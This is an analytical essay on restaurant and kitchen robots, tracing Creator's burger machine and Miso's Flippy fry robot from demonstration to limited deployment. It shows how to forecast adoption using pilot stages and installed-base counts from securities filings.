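# Why restaurant and kitchen robots fell short of their demonstrations, and how to forecast deployment from the record

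## What kitchen robots were built to do

Restaurant and kitchen robots do part of a cook's work, such as turning burgers, lowering fry baskets, topping pizzas or filling salad bowls. Since the early 2010s a series of companies, many of them young American firms, has built such machines and given demonstrations, in which a machine does its task under conditions its maker chose. The machines usually did cook the food, but most of the companies closed, shrank or stayed in a handful of sites. Anyone who sees the next demonstration has to judge whether that machine will turn out differently, which first requires understanding the kitchen.

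### The kitchen, station by station

In a fast-food kitchen, cooking stations feed an assembly station. Ulfig and Venetucci patented one such layout in *Kitchen layout, system* (1997), with the grill, oven or fryer in one area and assembly in another. The business-school case *McDonald's* (Johnson, 2025) describes the version that McDonald's began installing in its American restaurants in 2000.

One person runs the clamshell grills, which cook both sides of the patties at once and open on a timer when the meat is done. The cook moves the patties to a heated cabinet and throws out any still there after 20 minutes. Burger King automated the cooking further. A worker feeds patties into a broiler, and they come out cooked at the other end 80 seconds later.

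A worker tips six-pound bags of frozen fries into a dispenser, which drops a pound and a half at a time into each basket. A timer runs the frying, but workers have to lift out the basket, then salt and bag the fries. According to Johnson, the dispenser is called the "robotic automatic machine", so fast-food kitchens were using the word "robotic" long before the start-ups arrived.

Sandwich assembly takes at least two people. An "initiator" toasts the bun and adds sauce from a dispenser that measures the dose. An "assembler" adds pickles, lettuce, cheese and meat, then wraps the sandwich. At chains that sell bowls, salads or burritos, workers assemble each order from trays of ingredients along a counter called the makeline. Drinks need less labour, because customers fill their own soft-drink cups and staff pour only the coffee and shakes.

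Much of the remaining work is not tied to a station. O*NET OnLine, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, lists among a fast-food cook's tasks washing and cutting food, cleaning surfaces and utensils, restocking, taking deliveries, checking quality, and taking orders and payment. According to O*NET, the occupation employed 669,500 people in 2024, at a median wage of $14.50 an hour.

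The repetitive work in a kitchen is cooking, portioning and, on a simple menu, assembly. Ordinary equipment had taken over much of it before robots arrived. People still loaded and emptied the machines, carried things between them, and did the work that changes from hour to hour, like cleaning up a spill or noticing that the lettuce has wilted.

A machine that does one kitchen task may not reduce the number of workers a restaurant needs. In *Simulation of Restaurant Operations Using the Restaurant Modeling Studio*, Brann and Kulick (2002) describe a computer model of fast-food kitchens based on eight years of work with their operators. They report that a typical restaurant needs between 3 and 15 workers depending on sales, and that staffing can change every 15 minutes at peak times. A worker who finishes one task takes the next that needs doing, often at another station. With four people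 on shift, nobody is only a fry cook, so a frying machine may save a quarter of one person's time and a quarter of another's without letting the manager send anyone home.

### Why investors thought the work was ripe

The case for kitchen robots began with how much of the work looked mechanical. *Robots Invade Restaurants* (Bishel, 2018) cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that 73 percent of what food-service and accommodation workers do could be automated. That figure measures technical potential across activities and leaves out the cost of the machines. A machine that does 73 percent of a job also still needs someone to do the rest.

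The larger argument for kitchen robots was financial. At limited-service restaurants, where customers order and pay before eating, pay and benefits took a median 31.7% of sales in 2024, according to the National Restaurant Association's *Restaurant labor costs are well above historical averages* (2025). The share was about 28% in the association's reports from 2010 to 2016. Median income before tax was only 4.0% of sales (National Restaurant Association, 2025). If a restaurant with those median figures cut its labour costs by a tenth, at no cost, it would keep about 7 cents of each dollar of sales before tax instead of 4. Labour can be a smaller share at large chains, such as the burrito chain Chipotle (2026), where it was 26% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 25% a year before.

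Restaurants also pay to replace staff who leave. Hourly turnover in limited-service restaurants ran at 110% a year in the third quarter of 2025, down from 133% in 2019, and replacing one hourly worker costs about $2,706, according to Black Box Intelligence's *State of Restaurant Workforce* (2025). At those rates, a restaurant with 20 hourly staff would spend around $60,000 a year on replacements. The fry station was an obvious first target for robots. Deep fryers are the leading cause of burns in restaurants, according to *Young Worker Safety in Restaurants*, a US government safety guide. In *Meet your new robot fry cooks* (Rogelberg, 2026), Rich Hull, who runs the robot maker Miso Robotics, says short-order cooks are among the hardest staff to keep.

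Minimum wages added urgency, especially in California, where many of the ventures started. Fortune's *California's fast food workers get a huge raise to at least $20* (2023) reported a deal that guaranteed fast-food workers there at least $20 an hour from April 2024 if their chain has 60 or more locations nationwide, and that lets a council raise the rate each year through 2029. The federal minimum has been $7.25 since 2009, according to the Conejo Valley Guide's *California Minimum Wage Increased from $16.50 to $16.90 Per Hour*. The same machine can therefore replace much more expensive labour in Los Angeles than in a low-wage state.

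Parts of this case have weakened. Restaurants could not find staff after the pandemic, but by November 2026 Restaurant Dive was describing a cooler labor market, with 6.9% unemployment in accommodation and food services in October. The National Restaurant Association counts an average of 598,000 monthly quits in the sector in 2026, down from 787,000 in 2022, though September's figure jumped to 719,000. Wages have stayed high, averaging $20.39 an hour in September for restaurant workers below management.

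Higher minimum wages strengthen the wage argument for robots but may weaken the turnover argument, because better-paid workers may quit less often. In the 22 states that raised their minimum wage in 2025, limited-service turnover was 19% lower than elsewhere, according to Black Box Intelligence's *May 2026 Monthly Second Helping* (2026). Those states differ in other ways, so the wage may not be the cause. California's $20 wage has not obviously led restaurants to rush to replace people. *What Fox News won’t report* (2026), from the California governor's office, cites a University of California, Berkeley study that found no job losses among the roughly 730,000 workers covered, though the office was defending its own policy.

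### Two designs

Engineers took two approaches to automating kitchens. One was fixed automation, in which a machine is built around one product. Creator, a San Francisco company, made a burger machine that sliced and toasted the bun, added toppings, and ground and cooked the meat inside one glass-fronted unit. The Infinite Kitchen, a bowl-filling line now owned by the food company Wonder, spins each bowl on a turntable while ingredients drop in. PYMNTS's *Wonder’s Robot Cooks Circles Around Every Human on the Line* (2026) gives its speed as 500 bowls an hour, compared with 30 to 45 for a person.

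The other approach is to put a general robot arm into an existing kitchen, as Miso did with Flippy, an arm for grills and later fryers. The restaurant keeps its equipment and its menu, and new software can give the arm a new task.

Fixed automation is fast because every part makes one motion with one ingredient, but it usually needs a kitchen planned around it, and a new menu item can mean new hardware. An arm is more flexible but slower, and it has to work with baskets, trays and aisles designed for people. Henny Admoni, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Bishel that cooking involves thousands of small movements, such as opening a refrigerator and grabbing a jar, that people take for granted and robots still struggled with in 2018.

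Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues in Rogelberg's article that restaurants will see the real gains only if they redesign the whole operation, since a big machine in a cramped kitchen can slow everyone else down. He is probably right about the gains, but redesigning a whole chain would be slow. McDonald's had over 41,000 restaurants in 2024 and planned to open about 2,100 that year, so a machine that needed a new building could reach only about a twentieth of the chain a year, even if every new restaurant had one.

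Some machines fall between the two designs. Chipotle has tested an automated makeline, built with the start-up Hyphen, that fills bowls under the counter while people make burritos on top. Customer Experience Dive reported that bowls account for nearly two-thirds of the chain's digital orders, and Chipotle (2025) reported that digital sales were 36.7% of food and drink revenue in the third quarter of that year. By a very rough estimate from these figures, the machine could handle a quarter of what a restaurant sells. This estimate describes the machine's task coverage, the share of a station's work that it does, which is easy to overlook when the bowls are coming out quickly.

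The main ventures, in order:

| Year | Machine | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Flippy, robot arm | Miso Robotics first shows it | Rogelberg |
| 2018 | Creator, burger machine | Opens its restaurant in San Francisco | Bishel |
| 2018 | Zume (pizza) and Spyce (bowls) | Both in business, in California and Boston | Bishel |
| 2024 | Autocado (avocado cutter) and Hyphen makeline | Chipotle tests each in one restaurant | Customer Experience Dive |
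| 2025 | Infinite Kitchen, developed by Spyce | The salad chain Sweetgreen sells Spyce to Wonder | Rogelberg |
| 2026 | Infinite Kitchen | Works in more than 20 Sweetgreen restaurants; Wonder plans 50 to 100 installations for 2027 | PYMNTS |

### From demonstration to routine use

A pilot follows the demonstration. It is a trial in one or a few working restaurants, and the customer makes no commitment to buy more. A rollout is planned installation across a chain after a pilot. Routine use begins when managers schedule staff on the assumption that the machine will work. The installed base, the number of machines working in customers' kitchens on a given date, measures a product's progress.

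Haris Khan, a vice president at Chipotle, described the chain's version of these steps, a "stage-gate" process, in *An Inside Look at Chipotle's Stage-Gate Process for New Products* (Ebinger, 2022). A project should be 50 to 60 percent ready before it enters a single restaurant and 80 percent ready before it enters a whole market. Only then can it go to every restaurant. Managers can stop it at any point if it fails operationally, financially or with customers. The quesadilla, which needed no robot, spent almost two years in testing.

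Equipment goes through the same gates. Hospitality Technology's *Chipotle Reveals Latest Technology Pilots* reported that Chippy, a tortilla-chip robot Miso made with Chipotle, moved from Chipotle's test centre to one restaurant in Fountain Valley, California, before any decision on national use. When the chain was testing its avocado cutter and automated makeline at one site each, it was already sending a plain two-sided grill to 74 restaurants, though the robots got much more news coverage that month.

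A pilot can also expand and still be cancelled. In 2021 McDonald's was using software to take drive-through orders by voice at ten Chicago restaurants. The software was nearly 85% accurate, and a person stepped in on about a fifth of orders. The trial grew to nearly 100 restaurants before McDonald's ended it in June 2024, as Johnson recounts.

Ventures fall short in several ways, of which closure is the easiest to see. In a change of business, the company survives but gives up the robot or the restaurant built around it. Kernel, a vegan restaurant in Manhattan with a robot arm in its kitchen, shut within a year and came back as a sandwich shop that relied more on people. A quiet scale-back is a pilot or rollout that ends or shrinks without an announcement. Often the only trace is a lower count of machines, or a customer's name missing from a later company filing. Partial deployment is lasting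 use at some sites, or for some steps of the job, that falls short of what the company announced. Because scale-backs, unlike closures, do not make headlines, a forecaster who collects cases from memory will miss many failures, and probably some modest successes that got no follow-up coverage.

### How a chain buys a machine

Chains judge a machine by its effect on the whole kitchen. Foodservice Equipment Reports' *It's About Time… And Motion* describes a time-and-motion study in which the burger chain Smashburger compared grills, including how each would affect the other equipment and the workflow. The chain cut cook times by a third and then had to balance the faster grill with the rest of the line. Brann and Kulick tell of an operator that simulated three kitchen designs before refitting hundreds of stores. Two of the designs performed about the same with nine workers, and one did better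 only when the modellers added a tenth. Testing at a single staffing level could therefore have led the operator to choose the wrong design.

Who has to agree to a new machine depends on who owns the restaurants. Chipotle owns nearly all of its own, so head office can decide alone. It has also put $100 million into a fund that backs equipment start-ups, including the makers of the avocado cutter and the makeline. McDonald's runs only about 5% of its restaurants. Most of the others belong to licensees who pay it a percentage of sales, and some of those licensees also supply the capital to build. A machine that saves labour without raising sales would therefore benefit the licensee but do little for McDonald's income, even though head office would have to approve and support it.

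Many owners also have little to spend. In 2026, 42% of operators said their restaurant was not profitable, according to the National Restaurant Association's *Elevated costs continue to pressure restaurant profitability*. This is one reason makers offer robot-as-a-service, in which restaurants, instead of buying the robot, pay a monthly fee that includes software and repairs.

### The forecasting question

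To forecast how likely a robot that demonstrably does its task is to be widely used, and by when, we first need to define wide use. A workable threshold is routine use in 1,000 restaurants, about a third of Chipotle's 2022 total and a fortieth of McDonald's. The burger chain White Castle has said it wants the Flippy robot in a third of its 350 locations, or about 117 restaurants.

With the threshold and a date fixed, the forecast breaks into steps:

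P(wide use by the date) = P(pilot) × P(rollout, given a pilot) × P(wide use by the date, given a rollout)

If, purely for illustration, each of the three steps had an even chance, the chance of completing all three would be one in eight. The steps also take time. The quesadilla needed almost two years, and the McDonald's voice trial ran for about three without reaching a rollout, so half of a five-year forecast period can pass before the first large order. A demonstration is evidence mainly about the first step. Estimates for the other two have to come from how earlier machines did in customers' kitchens.

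## Judging what a demonstration shows: burger machines

The maker chooses the conditions of a demonstration, so the first step in judging one is to list what the maker held fixed. The food is usually uniform, with buns of one size and tomatoes of one firmness, whereas a restaurant cooks whatever its supplier delivers. The layout suits the machine, and no staff have to get past it to reach the fryer. The machine may run for ten minutes instead of the hours of a restaurant shift. Engineers stand nearby, so an intervention, meaning any moment when a person must clear, reset, refill or correct the machine, needs no extra staff and can pass unnoticed. Cleaning happens after the audience has left.

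Engineers sensibly start with easy conditions, but a machine that works under them may fail as soon as one changes, and in a restaurant most of them change at once. Creator's all-in-one burger machine and Miso's Flippy arm make good practice cases because their makers chose opposite designs.

### Momentum Machines, later Creator

Momentum Machines, later called Creator, hoped in 2012 to have its machine in five burger restaurants the next year and in 1,500 by 2017, according to Xconomy's *Hamburgers, Coffee, Guitars, and Cars* (2012). Meeting the 2017 target would have passed the threshold of 1,000 restaurants within five years of the first public showing.

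The demonstration took place on 6 June 2012 at the demo day of Lemnos Labs, a San Francisco programme that trained and funded young hardware companies. Xconomy's reporter watched the prototype grill a patty, layer it with lettuce, tomato, pickles and onions, put it in a bun and wrap it, all within minutes. The company expected the machine to replace two or three full-time workers and save a restaurant up to $90,000 a year. Alexandros Vardakostas, a co-founder whose family ran burger restaurants, said of employees, "It's meant to completely obviate them."

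Other early coverage went further. Gizmodo's *This Robo-Griller Can Flip 360 Burgers an Hour* described a machine that left people only to take the money and hand over the burger. Business Insider quoted the company's website as claiming that the machine "does everything employees can do, except better".

A demonstration of a single burger doesn't test whether the machine can make 360 an hour. By 2018 it needed about five minutes per burger, so that rate would mean having 30 burgers in progress at any moment (six a minute for five minutes), all toasting, cooking and moving along without getting in each other's way.

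The finished machine was 14 feet long and contained 20 computers, 350 sensors and 50 actuators (the parts that move things), according to Fortune's *The World's First Robot-Made Burger Is Here* (2018). Each burger began with a whole brioche bun. Air pressure moved a wooden block that pushed the buns along a tube, lasers tracked their position, and blades split each one to order. The halves then went down a vertical toaster, where 16 paddles on a camshaft moved them through a buttering station and pressed them against three hot plates. From there they dropped into an open box on a conveyor.

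Pumps added sauce by the millilitre through a nozzle that moved like the pen of a plotter. Tomatoes, onions and pickles slid under their own weight onto blades, and shredded lettuce and grated cheese followed. Out of customers' sight, the machine ground the beef, keeping the strands parallel so the patty would be tender, and cooked both sides at once. The patty landed on the cheese at the end of the line.

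Much of this had failed in some earlier form, the engineers told *Make:* ("How Two California Kids Overcame Doubters to Automate the Freshest Burger Ever", 2020). Stacked buns squashed each other, and blown air dried them out. The team tried a ready-made infrared toaster, then one of its own, before settling on hot plates. The first grill used gas burners from three shop-bought barbecues and ran so hot that wires three feet away began to melt. The grinder worked badly when warm, so an engineer gutted the office fridge to cool it. Slicing a tomato probably took longer than anything else, because the last slice is so hard to cut. Vardakostas said the general problem was that "robots need to meet food, which is squishy and variable".

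Each of these problems took time to find and fix, and the 2012 demonstration had not shown how many there would be. The company took over its San Francisco premises in early 2016 and used them as a test kitchen for more than two years. The World Economic Forum's *This robot powered restaurant is edging human workers out of a job* (2017) used the present tense in its headline in June 2017, a year before the restaurant served anyone. The restaurant served its first public lunches in June 2018, six years after the demo day.

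At first Creator sold burgers to ticket-holders at two lunchtimes a week. In September 2018 it began admitting walk-in customers at three lunchtimes a week, according to KGO's *Robots making burgers for the public in San Francisco restaurant* (2018). Time Out's *Creator* listed its hours as 11:30 to 2, Wednesday to Friday. That is seven and a half hours a week, about a tenth of the 77 hours a burger restaurant is open if it trades from 11 to 10 every day. Creator did not open five days a week until January 2020, and it added dinner that March, according to The Spoon's *Creator Temporarily Closes its Robot Restaurant*. The short hours may have left time for cleaning and repairs, or they may only have suited a district of offices. Either way, after eighteen months of trading Creator had not yet tested the machine over a full restaurant week.

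The machines were also slower than the early claims. Fortune reported an output of up to 120 burgers an hour, and less in the first weeks. Cansler (2020), in *Can a robot become the ultimate burger 'Creator?'*, gives 120 an hour for each of the two machines, a third of the speed reported in 2012.

The staffing is more revealing. Vardakostas estimated that about nine employees worked during opening hours, which he thought was fewer than at a burger place. MPR News' *Fad or the future?* (2018) reported about ten at a lunch that summer. People loaded ingredients, took orders, served burgers, and made all the fries, salads and other sides. Some of this labor was a choice, since Vardakostas had ruled out ordering kiosks. Still, nine is well within the range of 3 to 15 workers that Brann and Kulick found in typical fast-food restaurants.

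The 2012 pitch may have been right about the two or three jobs. McDonald's has a grill cook, an initiator and an assembler, and Creator's machine did nearly everything those three people do. The mistake was to treat their stations as the whole restaurant, which also had to cook fries, serve customers and keep the machine stocked.

Time Out's review called Creator's $6 burgers "damn good for the price". The restaurant was sound evidence that a machine could make a burger people would happily pay for, but much weaker evidence that a chain could run on such machines.

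### SoftBank, Daly City and the end of Creator

Expansion needed far more than the $25 million Creator had raised. Axios' *Scoop* (2020) reported that SoftBank's Vision Fund, a very large technology fund, had signed a preliminary agreement to invest many times that sum. The agreement was exclusive for six months, which presumably kept Creator from seeking other investors. SoftBank delayed repeatedly, though it agreed to wire $10 million to $15 million as a show of good faith. By December 2019 several of Axios's sources considered the original deal dead, while a source close to SoftBank said talks were continuing.

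SoftBank's decision to abandon its deal with Creator is weak evidence about the machine. In the same months SoftBank also abandoned deals with a home-care company and a maker of sales software, and some of Axios's sources blamed the fund's own trouble raising money. The failed deal does show how vulnerable Creator was, since after eight years it had one restaurant with short hours and still depended on a single very large investment to open more.

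Then the pandemic emptied the offices around the restaurant. Creator built a kind of airlock to hand over burgers without contact, but it closed its only site in 2020. It reopened in a shopping centre in Daly City, just south of San Francisco, with a redesigned machine that The Spoon's *Creator Re-Opens With a New Burger-Making Robot Customers Can Control* describes. The new machine cooked a burger in under four minutes and offered 25 sauces and seasonings, but people now handled the lettuce, tomato and cheese. Creator had dropped automated tomato slicing, the task its engineers had spent the longest on.

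Vardakostas called the new system "way more reliable", and removing the tomato slicer probably helped, since that left one fewer part that could jam. The trade was sensible, but it meant the second machine did less of the job than the first. Anyone forecasting from the 2018 machine would have expected each new version to do more.

Vardakostas planned to license the machine to other restaurants, some under Creator's brand and some under their own. According to The Spoon, Creator shut down in March 2023 without having sold any part of its system. Buck Jordan, an investor who helped found Miso Robotics, had argued that Creator could have sold pieces of its technology separately instead of waiting for the complete restaurant. He said at a 2023 industry event that a robotics company needs two or three years to reach a product it can sell. Creator took about twice that long to sell its first burgers.

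Jordan's argument is plausible, but Creator never tested it. A bun slicer or a sauce dispenser would have had to compete with ordinary equipment that already did much of the same work more cheaply. Jordan also had a stake in the question, because Miso had started by automating one small part of making a burger.

### Flippy at the grill

Miso put Flippy to work at a CaliBurger restaurant in Pasadena, California, in March 2018. The robot was a six-jointed arm on a small wheeled cart. Cameras, thermal sensors and 3-D sensors located the patties on the grill, and software used their readings to determine when to flip and remove each one. The restaurant's ordering system sent orders to the robot.

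According to KQED, a person stood beside Flippy and laid the patties on the grill, added the cheese at the right moment, put on lettuce and sauce, and wrapped the burger. Flippy turned the patties and lifted them off.

The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Burger-flipping robot decommissioned* gives a rate of 150 burgers an hour for Miso's robot, and Trusted Reviews gives up to 2,000 a day. At 150 an hour, 2,000 burgers would take more than 13 hours without a break, with a person laying down fresh patties the whole time.

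CaliBurger switched Flippy off after one day. News coverage had drawn crowds, and reports differ on what went wrong. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the robot could not keep up with demand, while HR Reporter's *Burger-flipping 'worker' goes offline after first day* suggested that the restaurant could not handle the extra orders. Anthony Lomelino, the chief technology officer of CaliBurger's parent company, said the problem was mostly timing. Cooks talk to each other as they work, he explained, but Flippy kept its own pace. Bishel recounts that it also consistently put burgers on the wrong tray. The staff had to "choreograph" their movements around the arm.

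These accounts are consistent if the weak point was the handover between the arm and the workers. A patty that comes off late or lands on the wrong tray holds up the worker waiting to dress it, and when the restaurant is crowded, these delays add up. Opening-day crowds are a harsh test for new equipment, but burger restaurants have a lunch rush every day, so a machine that works only when the kitchen is quiet is not much use to them.

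Miso adjusted the robot's pacing, and CaliBurger trained some employees as "Chef Techs" to work alongside it and monitor it. Flippy was back at the grill about two months later, and Smith (2018), in *This robot named Flippy can cook your hamburger for you*, found it cooking in June. The demonstration had shown that an arm could find and turn a patty, but the station needed a robot that could keep pace with the rest of the kitchen. Getting closer to that took about two months of changes and a new duty for the staff.

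CaliBurger planned to have Flippy in most of its American restaurants by the end of 2019. Instead, Miso released a version with fry baskets that year, and Rogelberg reports that its partnership with CaliBurger later ended. Rich Hull, Miso's chief executive, told her that the first two generations of such products are "necessary experiments".

A more specific reason Miso kept the arm but changed the food may be that frying suits a robot better than grilling burgers. Turning a patty takes a few seconds, and a person had to be at Flippy's grill just before and just after. Clamshell grills had already removed the step at chains such as McDonald's. The Economist's *The rise of the robochef* treated Flippy at the grill as a gimmick to entertain customers. A fry basket, by contrast, has a handle of fixed shape, holds several portions and cooks by a timer, and people are glad to keep away from hot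 oil. This explanation is an inference from how the two stations work.

### Newer burger machines

The robot maker ABB has since announced BurgerBots, a restaurant in Los Gatos, California, where two of its robots assemble burgers inside a self-contained cell. One is the FlexPicker, a fast picking robot, and the other is YuMi, which ABB designed to work alongside people. ABB also reports that 89% of hospitality managers in a survey were open to robots taking on some tasks. The one site ABB names is a better measure of demand so far, because managers can be open to robots without committing to use them.

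The Creator name is also in use again. Informa Connect's *creator burger*, a profile for a restaurant industry conference in April 2026, presents the company as a "robotics-powered restaurant platform". The machine it describes slices toppings again, unlike the Daly City version. The profile gives no number of restaurants, so a forecaster should count none until the company names one.

### Questions to ask of a demonstration

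A maker whose machine has spent a few months in a working restaurant can answer most of these questions. If the maker cannot answer one, the forecaster should assume nobody has tested that condition yet.

- What happens when the food changes? Creator's engineers tested their bun feed with a drinks bottle of exactly the same diameter as the bun. Ask what the machine does when the bakery sends a slightly wider one.

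- Has the machine worked anywhere except where its builders tuned it? In 2015 the Creator team had 24 hours to move a prototype to a resort for an investor demonstration. The conveyor started running backwards at full speed and threw burgers against the back wall. A badly fitted wire had shorted during the move.

- How many items did it make in a row? Make: saw Creator's toaster drop its buns accurately, apart from an occasional one that landed upside down. At 120 burgers an hour, a fault in one burger out of a hundred comes round more than once an hour.

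- Who was standing by? In 2018 Creator had a team of about 40 people behind its single restaurant, and about nine of them worked the lunch. A chain restaurant with the same machine would have the nine and perhaps a phone number.

- Which steps did people do before and after the machine? Flippy's maker could truthfully say that it flipped burgers, but someone else still had to lay down, dress and wrap every one of them.

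- What could the audience not see? Vardakostas called Creator the most transparent restaurant he knew of, and most of the machine stood behind glass. The exceptions were the grinder and the grill, partly because the company thought customers might not want to watch meat being ground.

- Who cleans it, and how long does that take? Creator's machine ground raw beef, grated cheese and pumped sauces, all of which leave residue. Fortune's reporter described its parts in detail without giving a cleaning time, and it is an easy thing to forget to ask when the burger is good.

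- Does the customer have its own reasons to say yes? Miso grew out of an idea that Jordan shared with John Miller, the head of CaliBurger's parent company, according to Caltech. Flippy's first restaurant therefore belonged to one of the people who had wanted the robot built, and its plan to install more told a forecaster little about what an unconnected chain would do.

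## Counting the machines in service: fry-station robots

After a successful demonstration, a maker announces customers. Adding up the announcements gives too high a total, because companies publicise new customers and seldom mention lost ones. A forecaster needs the number of machines still in service, which is usually hard to find because most makers of kitchen robots are private and do not have to publish it.

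Miso Robotics, the maker of Flippy, raises money by selling shares to the public online, so American securities law requires it to file reports. Miso reported 17 Flippy machines in customers' kitchens in October 2023, 13 in January 2025 and 14 at the end of 2025. One customer alone had planned for about 100.

### How Flippy fries

In an offering circular for potential investors, Miso Robotics (2026) says it moved Flippy from the grill to the fryer because many restaurants serve fries with almost everything, while even busy restaurants may cook only modest numbers of burgers. The circular lists the current machine's parts: an overhead rail, a robot arm, cameras, a control unit, a safety system, a set of baskets and a tablet with software for the staff.

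A worker puts food into the machine's input bins. Cameras photograph it, and image-recognition software classifies it as, for example, fries or chicken tenders. The classification and the restaurant's settings determine the food's cooking time and priority, and scheduling software orders the jobs accordingly. The arm moves along the rail, lowers each basket into the oil and lifts it out when the time is up. Flippy 2, the 2021 version, also emptied the cooked food into a heated holding area, and Rogelberg reports that the newest version can portion it too. Another program uses sensor data to find and clear faults automatically, which should reduce the number of interventions.

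People still bring the food, keep the bins full and serve the cooked food. At a chain like McDonald's, which already has a dispenser and a timer, the robot would mainly automate the lifting and carrying.

Fitting the machine into the kitchen may be harder than getting it to fry. Mike Bell, Miso's chief executive until 2023, said in Sacra's *What is the current state of restaurant automation* that chains like White Castle or Burger King have hundreds of building formats and dozens of foods to fry. According to Miso Robotics' press release *Miso Launches the Newest Flippy* (2025), earlier Flippys needed almost 20 feet of wall and the new one needs 9.5 feet. If those figures are right, the new machine should fit in many kitchens that had no room for the old one.

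### What the filings contain

Miso has sold shares under two American rules, Regulation A and Regulation Crowdfunding, which let private companies raise money from ordinary people. Both require an offering document and annual reports, and Regulation A also requires a half-year report with unaudited accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission receives these filings but does not vouch for their accuracy, so the number of robots in service is the company's own figure. It is still better evidence than a press release, because it comes with a date and appears in a document that people use to make investment decisions.

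In such a filing, the product description usually includes the installed base. A list of customer contracts gives start dates and, for contracts that have ended, the date the machine was removed. The accounts may separate one-time installation fees from monthly usage fees, which continue only while the machine stays. The risk factors, where a company warns investors about what could go wrong, often contradict its advertising. Miso warns in its risk factors that agreements with well-known brands "do not obligate those partners to lease or purchase" any robots.

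Comparing one year's filing with the next also helps. In January 2025, a warning in Miso Robotics' *Offering Memorandum Part II of Offering Statement* (2025) gave Jack in the Box and White Castle as examples of such brands. A year later, the same warning mentioned only White Castle.

### Three generations and five counts

Miso first used Flippy to fry food in 2019, at the baseball stadiums of the Los Angeles Dodgers and Arizona Diamondbacks. Rogelberg reports that it cooked 31,000 pounds of chicken tenders and Tater Tots there. In 2020 Miso hung the arm from a rail and tried it at a White Castle near Chicago. Flippy 2 followed in 2021. Miso expected the third generation in 2024 and was reporting newly installed units by January 2025, but it did not issue the press release launching the "newest Flippy" until November 2025.

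| Date | Machines in service | Customers Miso named |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 4 | |
| End of 2022 | 10 | |
| 1 October 2023 | 17 | White Castle, Jack in the Box "and others" |
| 27 January 2025 | 13 | White Castle, Jack in the Box |
| 31 December 2025 | 14 | White Castle, Insert Coin |

The first two figures cover all the hardware Miso had live with customers, so they may include a machine or two other than Flippy.

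The count grew quickly up to 2023, but by that autumn Miso Robotics had already begun removing machines. Someone forecasting from that growth could reasonably have expected 30 or 40 machines two years later. Miso explained the removals in *Business & Market Opportunity*, an extract from its late-2023 filings. A handful of older Flippys were taking up too much of its engineers' time, some because they were hard to reach and some because of long-running wifi trouble. Miso presented the removals as cost control, and they were, but they also showed that some of the 17 machines had cost more to maintain than Miso thought they were worth.

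Sixteen months later the count was down by four. The contract list accounts for two of these, at CaliBurger restaurants, if each restaurant had one robot. Miso named no customer for the other two, so that part of the scale-back is visible only in the counts.

### Customer by customer

White Castle is the customer that stayed with Miso. After the 2020 trial, White Castle and Miso aimed for up to ten more locations, and White Castle signed a long-term contract in February 2022. Miso has repeated in its filings that White Castle plans to equip nearly a third of its restaurants, a little over 100. At the end of 2025, White Castle and Insert Coin, a business in Washington state, had 14 robots between them, so White Castle had at most 13, in fewer than 4% of its roughly 350 restaurants.

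White Castle probably had 12 machines in January 2025, since Jack in the Box had only one of the 13 then in service. That would mean a net gain of only one machine over the year. At its average pace since signing the contract, a little over three machines a year, White Castle would need another 26 years to reach 100. Extrapolating from that pace is a poor way to forecast, but anyone who expects the chain to carry out its plan soon should be able to explain what will speed it up.

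White Castle is also Miso's best evidence. The chain has used the robots for five years, and Miso says in a press release that over 90% of staff who work with Flippy report good experiences and that they walk 87% less. These figures come from the maker, but a chain with no reported stake in Miso has kept paying for the machine, which fits the definition of partial deployment.

CaliBurger had more reason than other customers to keep its robots, because John Miller, the head of its parent company, also sat on Miso's board. Miso's contract list shows Flippy robots starting at CaliBurger's Shoreline restaurant in August 2021 and its Westlake restaurant in November 2021. Miso removed them on 3 and 2 December 2024, respectively. By January 2026, Miller was no longer on Miso's board.

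CaliBurger was also Miso's partner in CaliExpress, a restaurant one block from Miso's laboratory. Miso Robotics' *Miso's Proving Ground* advertised CaliExpress to investors as a place with "robots helping prepare the food from start to finish". In the 2026 circular, Miso described a "semi-autonomous kitchen" where Flippy cooked the fried items, and called the restaurant a summer "pop-up" that had closed as intended.

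Miso Robotics' *Semi-Annual Report* supports the claim about intentions, since it described a "limited time" restaurant before the opening. The word "summer" fits less well because the contract ran from November 2023 to September 2024, though a contract can start some time before a restaurant opens. For counting purposes, CaliExpress was closer to a demonstration than a pilot because Miso chose the site, its engineers worked a block away, and no independent customer was deciding whether to order more.

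The clearest failed pilot was at Jack in the Box. In April 2022, when the chain had more than 2,200 restaurants, Robotics & Automation News reported an agreement to put Flippy 2 and a drinks machine, Sippy, in one restaurant, with possible expansion in the months ahead. Jack in the Box and Miso agreed to end the pilot in October 2025, and in November Miso removed the chain's only Flippy.

Miso said it wanted to move away from long pilots. That is a sensible policy, but probably not the whole reason. If Jack in the Box had wanted more robots, it could have ended its pilot by ordering them, and after three and a half years it had not.

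Wing Zone, a chicken-wing chain, planned to put Flippy 2 in 20 Southern California locations, according to a May 2022 news item in Miso Robotics' *Exhibit 13.1*. Wing Zone does not appear by name in the contract lists of 2025 or 2026. The highest count Miso published across all customers was 17, so Wing Zone cannot have had all 20 robots in service on any date with a published count.

Some partnerships that look like orders for fry robots were for other things. The bakery chain Panera tried CookRight Coffee, a system of sensors and software that tracks how fresh the coffee is. Rogelberg reports that Miso ended its partnership with Panera, but this did not remove any Flippy robots from kitchens. Neither contract list includes Buffalo Wild Wings, which agreed in 2021 to test a version of Flippy for chicken wings.

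Chippy, Miso's robot at Chipotle, fried only tortilla chips. Miso's research spending rose from $11.2 million in 2021 to $20.2 million in 2022, and the company attributed most of the increase to Chippy. In its semi-annual report for mid-2023, Miso called Chippy "experimental" and the work at Chipotle "early development experiments". The 2026 circular lists "tortilla chip frying" among past experiments without naming Chippy or Chipotle.

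Bell pointed out that Chipotle's roughly 3,000 restaurants had dozens of different kitchen layouts. That made the chain awkward to equip, even though it had looked like a good customer for a single-purpose machine because it fries only chips.

### Checking an announcement against the count

In a May 2022 interview, Bell said that Miso was in the pilot stage with "upwards of fifteen global brands" (Sacra, *What is the sales process and go-to-market strategy of Miso Robotics*). He described trials of about 60 days, after which a customer could start a rollout. In both January 2025 and January 2026, Miso told investors that it had started five pilots in its history and that they had typically lasted about two years.

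Bell may have been counting trials in test kitchens, or talks that might lead to a trial. If so, what he called a pilot was a much weaker commitment than a pilot in the filings. A forecaster who relied on his figures would have counted three times too many pilots and expected each to end in about a twelfth of the time it actually took.

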